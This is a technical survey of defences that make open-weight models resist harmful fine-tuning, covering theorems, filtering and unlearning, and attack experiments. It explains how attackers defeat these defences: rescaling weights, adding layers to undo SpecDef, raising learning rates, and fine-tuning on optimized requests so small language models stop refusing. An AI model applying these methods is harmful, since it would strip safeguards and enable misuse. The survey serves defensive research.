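A model with a single ReLU unit, f(x) = max(0, wx), can be trapped on one input and still train on another. With w = −1, the output on the harmful input x = 1 is 0, and it stays 0 for every negative w. If the desired output is 1, the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is exactly zero. Gradient descent on this example therefore never changes w, at any learning rate, and neither does momentum or Adam from a fresh start. On the benign input x = −1 the output is 1, and the unit trains normally. A linear extractor could not be selective in this way, because its outputs for x and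 −x differ only in sign.

The example also helps in weighing the three objections to poor minima. The rarity of such minima in ordinary landscapes matters little when a defender shapes the landscape on purpose, and the difficulty of finding them in general does not prevent someone from constructing a particular one. The objection about noise is stronger, because the attacker can escape through random changes that carry w past zero or by resetting w to a positive number. A typical walk from −1 to 0 takes on the order of 10,000 steps with random changes of 0.01 per step, but only about 100 with changes of 0.1. The attacker is limited by how much noise the rest of the model can tolerate.

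Immunization is also harder in a large network. An attacker who trains all the weights can leave a point as soon as the harmful loss slopes down in any direction. The one-unit model has only one direction to block, but in a large network every unit that still responds to the harmful input adds another, unless changing that unit would not reduce the harmful loss.

The trapping method trains the model instead of constructing dead units by hand. Its objective simulates several steps of fine-tuning and limits the total reduction in harmful loss to the amount expected from the local geometry. Simulating more steps addresses a weakness of BECON, which simulates only one. For f(x) = abx released at (0.01, 0.01), extrapolating from the initial slope gives a loss reduction of about 0.0014 after 70 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, but the actual reduction is almost 0.5. An objective that compares the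 two over 70 steps would detect this gap.

The comparison covers only the steps the defender simulates. Starting from (0.0001, 0.0001), the first 20 steps reduce the loss by less than a millionth, yet the attacker still reaches an output of 0.99 after about 117 steps. Short simulations were enough in Henderson and colleagues' experiment on biographies, but neither that result nor the trapping objective comes with a theorem relating the number of steps a defender simulates to the number an attacker will need.

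## Impossibility results: what cannot be guaranteed against a capable attacker

However well a defender immunizes a model, the attacker can throw the weights away and train new ones. Henderson and colleagues write the saving that a released model offers an attacker as

E(θ) = C(θʳ) − C(θ)

C(θ) is the compute that the attacker's best procedure needs to reach a given performance on the harmful task from the released weights θ, and C(θʳ) is the compute it needs from random weights θʳ. Task blocking aims for an E of zero, where starting from the released model saves the attacker no compute. No defence can push E below zero, because an attacker can replace the released weights with random ones and then needs only C(θʳ). Strong resistance, under which a model never becomes harmful however long someone trains it, is therefore possible only if the definition excludes attackers who replace the weights.

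### The from-scratch ceiling

How much protection this ceiling allows depends on the task. In the original version of Henderson and colleagues' biographies, a network with random weights learned to guess gender with over 90% accuracy from only ten examples. Even a perfect block would have protected almost nothing, so they replaced the pronouns. The ceiling is much higher for a harmful task that requires broad knowledge of language and science, because the attacker would have to repeat the pre-training. In their 2024 paper, Rosati and colleagues leave the task of stopping attackers with the resources to do this to compute governance, meaning controls on access to large-scale computing.

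The attacker may also have another model that needs less training than a network trained from scratch. Henderson and colleagues point out that restricting access to one model achieves little if an equally capable one is openly available, and the same is true of immunizing it. In an experiment from their October 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-tiny to sort news articles by topic, then used unlearning, which tries to delete a capability from a trained model, on its ability to tell world news from business news. The unlearned model took 252 steps on average to relearn the distinction, while a network with random weights had not learned it after 1,000. But the ordinary pre-trained BERT-tiny, with new final layers, learned it in 75, so an attacker who cared only about this task would have downloaded that model instead.

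### The price of undoing curvature control

Below the ceiling, a defender can still hope to make fine-tuning slow. SpecDef does this by making the loss extremely steep in a few directions while keeping the model's outputs the same. Rosati and colleagues prove two theorems about such defences in their February paper on convergence rates.

Theorem 7 concerns any change to a network that leaves its outputs almost the same and can raise the largest singular value of the Hessian above whatever level the defender names. It makes three assumptions:

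- the network alternates between weight matrices and activation functions;
- the inputs have a limited size;
- the activation functions have slopes and second derivatives of at most about 1.

Under these assumptions, the change must act through the weight matrices. Each block of the Hessian is a product of inputs, derivatives of activation functions and weights. The assumptions bound the inputs and derivatives, so only the weights can make the product arbitrarily large. For example, in the model f(x) = abx, the curvature at an exact fit is (a² + b²)x². If x is at most 1 in magnitude, a curvature of 10,000 requires a or b to be at least about 71 in magnitude.

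The assumptions are mild for ordinary networks because pixel values and word embeddings are bounded, and common activation functions nearly satisfy the slope condition. Rosati and colleagues argue that the result extends to normalization layers that never divide by a variance close to zero, and to attention, whose sensitivity depends on its weight matrices.

Theorem 8 bounds the number of layers an attacker must add to reverse such a change. Let M be the largest singular value of any of the network's n weight matrices. An attacker can add at most (k − 1)·n layers to obtain a network that computes the same function but whose largest singular value is only the k-th root of M. The new network is at most about k times as deep. If M is a million, doubling the depth reduces the largest singular value to 1,000, and tripling the depth reduces it to 100. The defender can raise M further with almost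 no effort, but this helps little. Raising M from a million to a trillion only increases the k needed to reach 100 from 3 to 6.

Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small language model that, undefended, stops refusing within ten steps of harmful fine-tuning. Applying SpecDef to all its layers by itself more than doubled the number of weights. With a multiplier of 100,000, restoring fast fine-tuning took about four times as many weights again, rising to about six times with a multiplier of a million and ten times with ten million. This is steeper than the logarithmic growth that the theorem suggests for a fixed target. Rosati and colleagues explain that when they alter many layers, even moderately large singular values multiply from layer to layer, so the attacker has to reduce each of them further. In the example for which they report memory use and speed, memory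 use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

### How far the theorems reach

Rosati and colleagues conclude from these results that "any open-weight safety method maximizing convergence time for unsafe objectives" is vulnerable to the same attack, but the theorems support a narrower claim.

Theorem 8 is about the size of singular values, but a model with smaller singular values does not necessarily train faster. For example, the function f(x) = x can have the weights 100 and 0.01, or the weights 10, 10 and 0.01. The largest weight is ten times smaller in the second version, but the top curvature is still about 10,000 because the other two weights multiply the last one by 100. The appendix's argument bounds the curvature by a product of singular values and lowers one of them, but it does not account for the singular values from the added layers. The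 evidence that adding layers restores fast training is therefore experimental. When Rosati and colleagues altered one layer of Llama-3.1-8B with a multiplier of a billion, every attempt to retrain it on hazardous biology questions failed until they had added three layers. The model then passed 60% accuracy in 30 steps, compared with 80 steps for the undefended model.

Theorem 7 covers only defences that raise the top curvature without limit, and a defender can slow gradient descent in other ways. The immunized linear extractor θ = diag(0.1, 10) gave the harmful task a κ of 5,000. Dividing θ by ten leaves κ unchanged and reduces the largest singular value of θ to 1. Every root of 1 is 1, so the attacker gains nothing by using Theorem 8. The attacker could still use Newton's method or train on the raw inputs, but those attacks require separate arguments. BECON, the method of Nguyen and colleagues,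 aims for small gradients as well as a large κ. The cubic layer in *Gradient Immunity* has a slope of 3 at z = 1, which violates the assumption about activation functions.

For the remaining methods, Rosati and colleagues rely on their case against poor minima and large weight distances, which combines theorems about finding minima in general with observations about earlier methods. It doesn't prove that every such defence must fail. They are more cautious in their appendix than in the main text. There they examine existing defences for language models, find that the singular values hardly differ from those of the undefended model, and write that the framework "does not rule out these resistance methods as a class". They did break many of these defences in experiments. So the theorems limit what steep curvature can achieve, but the case against other ways of slowing an attacker still rests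 mostly on the defences that have failed so far.

### Accidents and determined attackers

A defence that someone can undo may still be worth having, depending on who is fine-tuning. Someone adapting a model to their own documents may weaken its refusals by accident, and a developer's reward-based training may drift towards unsafe behaviour because that behaviour scores well. Neither person is trying to get around the defence. Rosati and colleagues place both cases in the safety regime, where they consider limits on convergence speed useful.

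In the security regime, which covers determined attackers, Rosati and colleagues expect a large training cost to deter people with little skill or money, but not a state that wants to develop weapons. The deterrent may be weaker still, because if one skilled attacker pays that cost and publishes a harmful version, everyone else can download it.

### Removing information

A common explanation for the failure of safeguards is that they hide a harmful capability without removing it. If so, developers could filter harmful documents out of the training data or use unlearning afterwards. In October, Rosati and colleagues asked whether successful removal would guarantee slow relearning. They measured what remains by mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If Y is a fair coin toss, its mutual information with Z is one bit when Z is an always-correct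 report of the result, and zero when Z is a separate toss.

For filtering, the relevant quantity is the mutual information between the harmful data set and the released weights, which is zero if the harmful data had no influence on training. For unlearning, it is the mutual information between the correct answer Y and the model's representation Z, the list of numbers from which a last layer would compute an answer. If this second quantity is zero, no method of reading Z can predict Y better than guessing from how common each answer is. This is a more demanding standard than an ordinary test, which shows only that one method fails.

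A model can meet both standards and still learn the harmful task in one step. Let the input X be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the correct answer Y equal X. The model outputs aX, and the defender releases it with a = 0. It outputs zero for every input, so the output carries no information about Y. Since X² = 1, the squared-error loss is

½(aX − X)² = ½(a − 1)²

The slope at a = 0 is −1, so one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 moves a from 0 to 1. The model is then right on every input. The attacker needs only one example, because every example gives the same loss.

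To include filtering, Rosati and colleagues give the model a second weight for a benign task and train it only on safe data. The weight a stays at zero throughout this training, so the released weights are independent of the harmful data and the benign task works as before. Both kinds of mutual information are zero, but the hitting time, the number of steps until the harmful loss falls below the threshold, is only one. A certificate that covers this model and this attack and is based on either quantity alone therefore cannot guarantee more than the trivial minimum of one step at zero information.

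The attacker succeeds so quickly because the input already contains the answer and the model only has to pass it on. Filtering has a similar weakness in practice. A model can have zero mutual information with the removed documents and still have learned the underlying chemistry from ordinary textbooks.

The same problem arises in models with more than one weight. Suppose a linear layer Wφ(x) + b sits on top of fixed features φ(x). Unlearning can set W to zero and b to a constant, which removes all information about the answer from the layer's output. But the derivatives of that output with respect to W and b depend only on the features, so unlearning doesn't change them, and the layer remains as responsive to training as before.

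Rosati and colleagues built a version of this on Pythia-160M, a small language model, with news topics as the task to relearn. They multiplied the features by a number s and set the trainable matrix to zero, so the output was the same for every article. The attacker trained this matrix at a learning rate of 0.1.

| s | Median steps to 70% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.125 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 51 |
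| 0.02 | 306 |
| 0.015 or less | more than 500 |

The released output carries no information in any of these cases. The differences come entirely from s, which has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by s². At s = 0.02, an attacker can therefore raise the learning rate from 0.1 to 250 and follow the same path as at s = 1. Changing the learning rate fails to help only at s = 0, where the gradient is exactly zero.

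### Equivalent parameterizations

Reparameterizing a model changes its weights but not its outputs. It can change how fast the model trains, but it doesn't change mutual information. A certificate based on a quantity that is the same for all equivalent versions of a model therefore can't account for differences in their training speed.

Suppose the released model is f(x) = abx and outputs 1 at x = 1. The attacker wants it to output 2 there, and succeeds if the loss is 0.005 or less. At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent needs seven steps from (a, b) = (1, 1) but only one from (3, ⅓), and it diverges from (10, 0.1). All three versions compute the same function when released, so a certificate based only on outputs must give them the same lower bound on the number of steps. That bound cannot exceed one, because the version at (3, ⅓) needs only one step. To guarantee seven steps for (1,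 1), a certificate would have to use something that distinguishes the versions, such as their curvature.

Rosati and colleagues prove in general that, for a fixed attack, a certificate that ignores parameterization can guarantee no more than the hitting time of the fastest equivalent version of the model. Such a certificate could still be useful if the attack were slow on every equivalent version. If the attacker can change the parameterization before running the attack, the model's actual resistance is also limited to the hitting time of the fastest version the attacker can reach.

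The effect also appears in trained networks. One copy of the unlearned BERT-tiny took 280 steps to relearn, while an equivalent version with identical outputs took 25. The attacker used the same data and could choose among the same learning rates both times. This was a single run, but a difference in what the two versions revealed can't explain the gap.

### Training order

Mutual information also doesn't depend on when a model learned something. Suppose a model's output is its single weight θ, which starts at zero. The model trains on ten examples at a learning rate of 0.5. Nine are safe and have the label 0, and one is harmful and has a label Y that is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The harmful example moves θ halfway to Y, and each safe example after it halves θ. An attacker then fine-tunes the model on the harmful example at a learning rate of 0.1 until the loss is at most 0.01.

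| Position of the harmful example | Released θ | Information about Y | Steps to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.5 Y | 1 bit | 12 |
| First | about 0.001 Y | 1 bit | 19 |
| Left out | 0 | 0 | 19 |

When the harmful example comes first in training, the safe examples shrink its effect almost to nothing, but the sign of θ still reveals Y exactly. The model therefore keeps the full one bit of information about the harmful label, yet takes as long to relearn it as a model that never saw it. Moving the harmful example to the end leaves the information at one bit but makes relearning faster, because the attack starts from a lower loss. In a test on Pythia-160M, Rosati and colleagues also found that relearning tended to be faster when the relevant data came later in training. They did not measure mutual information in that test, so only the small example shows that relearning speed can change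 while the information stays exactly the same.

Filtering and unlearning may still slow relearning, because removing information can raise the loss at which an attack starts or change the gradients the attacker meets. Rosati and colleagues present their result as a limit on certificates that rely on information alone. Zero mutual information is still a guarantee about what the released representation reveals before anyone trains it further. To extend that guarantee to fine-tuning, a defender needs assumptions about how the removal affects the attacker's training dynamics, meaning how the weights, gradients and loss change from step to step.

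### What a guarantee would have to assume

A positive guarantee would have to add assumptions about the attacker, or drop the assumption that the attacker has the complete weights. The results above suggest what to add:

- A budget below the ceiling. The guarantee must exclude training from scratch, and it is worth little if a comparable unprotected model is available.
- Limits on the optimizer and learning rate. As in the thin bowl, a certificate can promise fewer steps the more freely the attacker may choose the learning rate. Li and colleagues find that existing methods overfit to the attacks their designers had in mind.
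- Limits on preparation. The guarantee must either forbid changes of parameterization before training or hold for the fastest version within the attacker's reach.
- Control over the whole course of training. A small gradient at release isn't enough, since near a saddle the gradient can grow quickly. The proof has to limit the attacker's progress at every later step, including after the features have changed.
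- A class of harmful data sets. In the one-step example, the inputs give the answer away. A guarantee of more than one step would have to exclude such cases or show why the model cannot exploit them quickly.

Even with all of these, the guarantee would cover only fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers consider the full range of changes to a released model, including editing weights directly, merging with other models and distillation. It reports that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across this range.

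The defender can enforce limits on the optimizer only by controlling the training. This is possible with a paid fine-tuning service, where customers submit data and never receive the weights. When people can download the weights, the defender can only predict what limits they will keep to.

Restricting access to the weights is therefore the more promising route to security. In 2024, Rosati and colleagues suggested achieving strong resistance with cryptographic locks, which prevent unauthorized changes to the weights. Their February paper adds hardware attestation, in which a chip proves what software it is running, and functional encryption, which lets someone compute chosen results from encrypted data without seeing the data. Any guarantee from these methods would depend on the security of the lock or the hardware, not on the shape of the loss.

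*OML* (2024) describes one such scheme, in which users pay the owner for each use of the model. An attacker who wants to reconstruct the protected layers has to buy enough examples of their behaviour to train replacements. This costs the price per query times the number of queries, plus the cost of training. The owner sets the price, and the minimum number of queries comes from learning theory. *OML* calls the result a provable lower bound on the attacker's cost, however capable the attacker is. But the bound applies only to reconstructing those layers. Someone who wants one harmful skill might need far fewer queries, or could obtain a substitute elsewhere.

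*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way for several parties to train and run a model together without any of them ever holding a complete, compatible set of weights. Pieces collected at different times don't fit together. In a test on a Llama model with about a billion weights, a model assembled from mismatched pieces was initially about as bad at predicting text as one with random weights. Repairing it by further training took roughly 60% of the computing needed to train from scratch. That is close to the most any defense could require, since an attacker can always train from scratch instead, but the test covered only one kind of attack and others might need less computing. Users also give up much of what an open release offers, because nobody can download the whole model and fine-tune it independently.

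## Experiments that vary the fine-tuning procedure

Without a certificate, the evidence that a model resists fine-tuning comes from failed attempts to fine-tune it, and it applies only to the procedures people tried. In their February paper on convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama language model protected by TAR, a defence that trains the model against simulated attacks, to restore knowledge of hazardous biology that TAR should have suppressed. At the lowest of five learning rates, the model's score on a multiple-choice test rose from 29% to only 31% in 510 steps, where guessing scores 25%. At the next rate up, it passed 60% after about 126 steps, and at the two highest after about 66.

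Someone who had run only the first test could have truthfully reported almost complete resistance. An immunization method can likewise succeed in its developers' own tests, and that result can be correct for the procedure they used. But a single successful attack puts an upper limit on the model's resistance, and further tests can only lower that limit.

### Changing only the learning rate

Rosati and colleagues compared nine defences that developers apply to a finished language model, with three runs at each learning rate. At the lowest rate, seven of the nine stayed below 60% for all 510 steps. At the highest rate, all nine reached 60%, taking between 20 and 66 steps on average.

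The attack was weak at the lowest rate, where even the undefended model needed 93 steps, compared with 10 at the highest rate. At the highest rate, the defences slowed the attacker by a factor of about two to seven, partly because the defended models started from lower scores (between 20% and 34%, compared with 48% for the undefended model). A higher rate isn't always faster. One defence lasted 43 steps at the second-highest rate and 63 at the highest, so an attacker has to try several rates, but this takes little compute when each attempt runs for a few dozen steps.

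SpecDef passed this test. At a large enough multiplier, fine-tuning ruined the model within about ten steps at every learning rate tested, and three curvature-aware optimizers did not get around the defense. But the SpecDef paper also shows that adding layers undoes it, so passing a test with many learning rates and optimizers does not show that a defense resists other kinds of attack.

Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that TAR struggled against fine-tuning and also damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Rosati and colleagues, in their October paper on information content, cite Zloczower and colleagues (2026) as further evidence that existing defences have limited robustness against attackers who adapt to them.

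### Changing the data, the procedure or the starting weights

Li and colleagues tested four immunization methods by changing one component of the attack at a time. The methods were IMMA; MIMA, which is Zheng and Yeh's extension of IMMA to several concepts at once; the condition-number method of Zheng and colleagues; and CLAMP, a 2026 method intended to keep working over thousands of fine-tuning steps.

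Each attack fine-tuned the immunized model and the original in the same way, and the gap is the percentage by which the immunized model's score fell short of the original's. A gap of 20 means the immunized model reached 80% of the original's score. A gap of zero means no protection is left, and a negative gap means the immunized model learned the harmful task better than the original did. For image generators, the score is the similarity between the generated images and reference images in an artist's style.

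The table averages their results for IMMA and CLAMP over five artists. For the learning rate and the rescaling, it shows results for the larger of the two changes they tried.

| What the attacker changes | Gap with IMMA | Gap with CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| Adds random noise to the images | 16.3 | 26.3 |
| Uses images from another generator | 13.3 | 21.3 |
| Describes the style without naming the artist | 9.1 | 23.6 |
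| Alters the images using the released model's gradients | 12.6 | 23.5 |
| Combines the previous three | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Raises the learning rate | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Rescales attention weights without changing the outputs | 8.1 | 9.6 |

Some of these changes take no skill. Captioning pictures with a description instead of a name more than halves IMMA's protection, and a person could do this without knowing that a defence exists. Li and colleagues found a likely reason in the weights. IMMA's changes amplified the protected artist's name 58 to 111 times in the layers that connect text and image, but other artists' names only 11 to 15 times. IMMA's protection therefore seems to be tied more to the name than to the style.

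The rescaling is a reparameterization that partly resembles a change of learning rate, so the last two rows may reflect one weakness rather than two.

The gap between the original and immunized models can also shrink because the original learns worse under the changed attack, which doesn't help the attacker. Raising the learning rate had little effect of this kind. It changed the original's similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most 0.024 for any artist, while the immunized model's similarity rose by between 0.038 and 0.209. The effect was larger with rescaling. For IMMA and Van Gogh, the gap fell from 17.6 to 7.4, but about half of that fall came from a 0.015 drop in the original's similarity, and the immunized model's similarity rose by only 0.016.

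Some protection survived changes to the fine-tuning procedure. CLAMP's gap for Kelly McKernan's style was 37.2 under the original procedure and 31.9 when the attacker combined the three data changes, and it never fell below 16.9. MIMA was at the other extreme. Across four groups of two or three artists, its average gap was 20.8 under the original procedure, 8.2 without the artists' names, and −5.3 at a higher learning rate. At that learning rate the gap was negative in all four groups, which means an attacker did better with the immunized model than with the original.

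### Image classifiers and the condition number

The tests on image classification come closer to the theory for linear models, because the attacker trains only a linear probe on a frozen network. Li and colleagues used four tasks, two on car models and one each on dishes and flowers. These are the gaps for the condition-number method:

| Task | Original procedure | Images altered using the released model | Adam as optimizer |
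|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 21.0 | −2.3 | 4.5 |
| Food-101 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Flowers-102 | 5.6 | −1.4 | 0.9 |
| VMMRdb-196 (cars) | 35.6 | 26.6 | 10.1 |

Immunization gave little protection on two of the tasks even under the original fine-tuning procedure. The gap also averages accuracy over five points during training, so it can be large even when the attacker has caught up by the end. On the flowers, under the original procedure, the immunized network finished at 78.7% and the original network at 78.1%. This fits the linear theory, in which a large κ only delays the attacker.

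The effect of Adam is also expected, because the theory is about plain gradient descent. The effect is larger than the gaps show, since each gap compares two models trained with the same optimizer. On VMMRdb-196, plain gradient descent reached an average accuracy of 7.8% from the immunized network and 11.7% from the original. Adam reached 15.6% from the immunized network, which is more than plain gradient descent reached from the original.

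Altered images work because the curvature depends on the attacker's inputs as well as on the network. On Stanford Cars, the effective number of directions in which the features vary fell from 2.0 to 1.5 with immunization, then rose to 3.2 with the altered images. On VMMRdb-196, the altered images reversed only about half of the reduction, and most of the protection held. Random noise of the same size left the gap almost unchanged on the dishes and the flowers, so the alteration has to be tailored to the released network.

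A mismatch can also arise when a defender has no real examples of the harmful task, and so might immunize on synthetic pictures made from the class names. When Li and colleagues did this and the attacker used real photographs, the gap fell from 21.0 to 6.7 on Stanford Cars, from 35.6 to 6.5 on VMMRdb-196 and from 5.6 to −5.0 on the flowers.

CLAMP lost a smaller share of its gap on Stanford Cars than on the flowers. With altered images, the gap fell from 38.1 to 17.0 on Stanford Cars and from 20.6 to 4.8 on the flowers. With a higher learning rate, it fell to 23.2 on Stanford Cars and 6.9 on the flowers.

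### Language models

Li and colleagues also applied CLAMP to three small language models that already refused harmful requests. After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, the immunized models gave harmful answers to 0.6% to 4.8% of new harmful requests. After fine-tuning on requests whose wording had been optimized against the released model, the rate was 59.8% to 82.3%. When the wording was instead changed with random additions, selected with the same search effort, the rate was at least 45 percentage points lower.

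The first result is weaker evidence for CLAMP than it appears, because the ordinary attack was weak, and a weak attack makes almost any defence seem adequate. For one of the three models, the reported gap implies that this attack brought even the original to a harmful rate of only about 6%. The optimized requests made harmful fine-tuning much more effective on both the original and immunized versions, and on that model the immunized version ended up slightly more harmful than the original.

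### Defenders who know what is coming

These defenses might have done better if the defenders had known about the attacks in advance. As one remedy, Li and colleagues immunized with five different prompts instead of one. When the attacker left out the artist's name, IMMA's average gap was 8.8, about the same as the 9.1 with one prompt. This was a weak test of the idea, because all five prompts contained the name. Immunizing on descriptions without a name might have worked better.

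The second remedy, immunizing at the attacker's own learning rate, did not help on average. At a moderately raised rate, the average gap had been 6.8 for IMMA and 20.6 for CLAMP. With matching rates, it was 6.0 for IMMA and 14.7 for CLAMP, though CLAMP still had a gap of 32 for one artist, Tyler Edlin. Li and colleagues explain their results mainly by overfitting to the simulated attacker, but if that were the only cause, matching the rates should have restored the protection. These methods also seem to have trouble stopping attacks at higher learning rates even when they simulate those rates.

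The experiments refute any broad claim that these four methods make a model resistant to harmful fine-tuning. They don't show that immunization is impossible, because they cover only four methods, mostly on one older image generator and one small classifier, and a future method might withstand all of these changes to the fine-tuning procedure. Proving impossibility would require showing that every possible way of changing the weights fails to immunize the model, which a list of successful attacks can't do. Existing proofs cover narrower cases, such as a linear model whose two tasks use the same inputs.

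### Filtering the training data

All the defences so far alter a model that has already learned the harmful material, or much of what it needs to learn it. Developers can intervene earlier by filtering the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). Their strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version used a classifier to review some of the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training and caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

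O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this better than models with safeguards added after training, by more than a factor of ten according to the paper. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles also failed to restore the filtered models' knowledge of the subject, though it quickly undid one of the safeguards added after training.

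A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone placed in its prompt. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of such material, helped against this, but no defence or combination of defences tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

The fine-tuning test used two runs each of full fine-tuning and LoRA, all at the same learning rate. In Rosati and colleagues' February comparison, a filtered model from this project did not reach 60% within 510 steps at the second-highest learning rate, but reached it in about 126 steps at the highest. That was still the longest any defence other than SpecDef lasted at that rate. The comparison did not include an unfiltered version of the same model, so we can't tell how much of the delay came from filtering.

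### The October re-test

In October, Rosati and colleagues compared the filtered and unfiltered models. Before fine-tuning, they rescaled some attention weights without changing the models' outputs. They used one rescaling to speed up the filtered model's training and another to slow down the unfiltered model's training. They then fine-tuned all versions for 293 steps on questions from a public biology benchmark.

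| Model | Final accuracy in training | Accuracy on new questions | Median steps to 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to train faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to train more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

The filtered model that was rescaled to train faster caught up with the unfiltered one, which eliminated the advantage of filtering. The unfiltered model that was rescaled to train more slowly did worse than the ordinary filtered one, which reversed the advantage. Neither rescaling added or removed any information, so a difference in relearning speed between two models is not enough to determine how much a filter has removed.

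The introduction to the October paper goes further and suggests that filtering "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect" after accounting for parameterization. The experiment is too small to support this, and the body of the paper limits the conclusion to these runs and this training budget. Each version had three runs, all at one learning rate. The test used only 100 new questions, so the remaining difference between 54% and 60% is six questions, which could be chance or a real benefit of filtering.

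The comparison is also uneven, because only the filtered model was rescaled to speed up its fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues themselves state that resistance depends on the fastest version an attacker can reach. A fair comparison would therefore use the fastest reachable version of each model, and the unfiltered one might again be faster.

The re-test also differs from the original experiment. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on scientific text and tested knowledge with questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone, because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full benchmark. The re-test used the full benchmark for both training and testing, so a model could improve partly by learning such tricks. The model with ordinary filtering (45.3%) and the slowed unfiltered model (42.7%) both ended up near that 46%. O'Brien and colleagues do not appear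 to have published a reply.

### Suppression during training

A newer experiment gives the attacker more freedom from the start. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to about a billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them for regular training steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The attacker fine-tuned each finished model on medical articles, at whichever learning rate and schedule worked fastest for that model, until it predicted such articles as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

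At the largest size, this took 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone, 0.15 million when unlearning followed the filtering, and 2.09 million with suppression during training. The advantage of suppression over filtering grew with model size, from a factor of three to a factor of twenty, and suppression reduced general ability only a little. Some differences between defences therefore remain when the learning rate is varied. But the test varied only the learning rate and its schedule, and a rescaling like the one in October might reduce the advantage.

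The figure for filtering alone is about 3,000 times lower than the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted. Different definitions of success may explain much of this gap, since a model can learn to predict the wording of medical articles well before it can answer medical questions. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the suppressed models still trailed the filtered ones on medical questions after catching up on the articles. Even so, the 2.09 million tokens are only about a ten-thousandth of the model's original training text, so the attacker is still very far from having to train a model from scratch.
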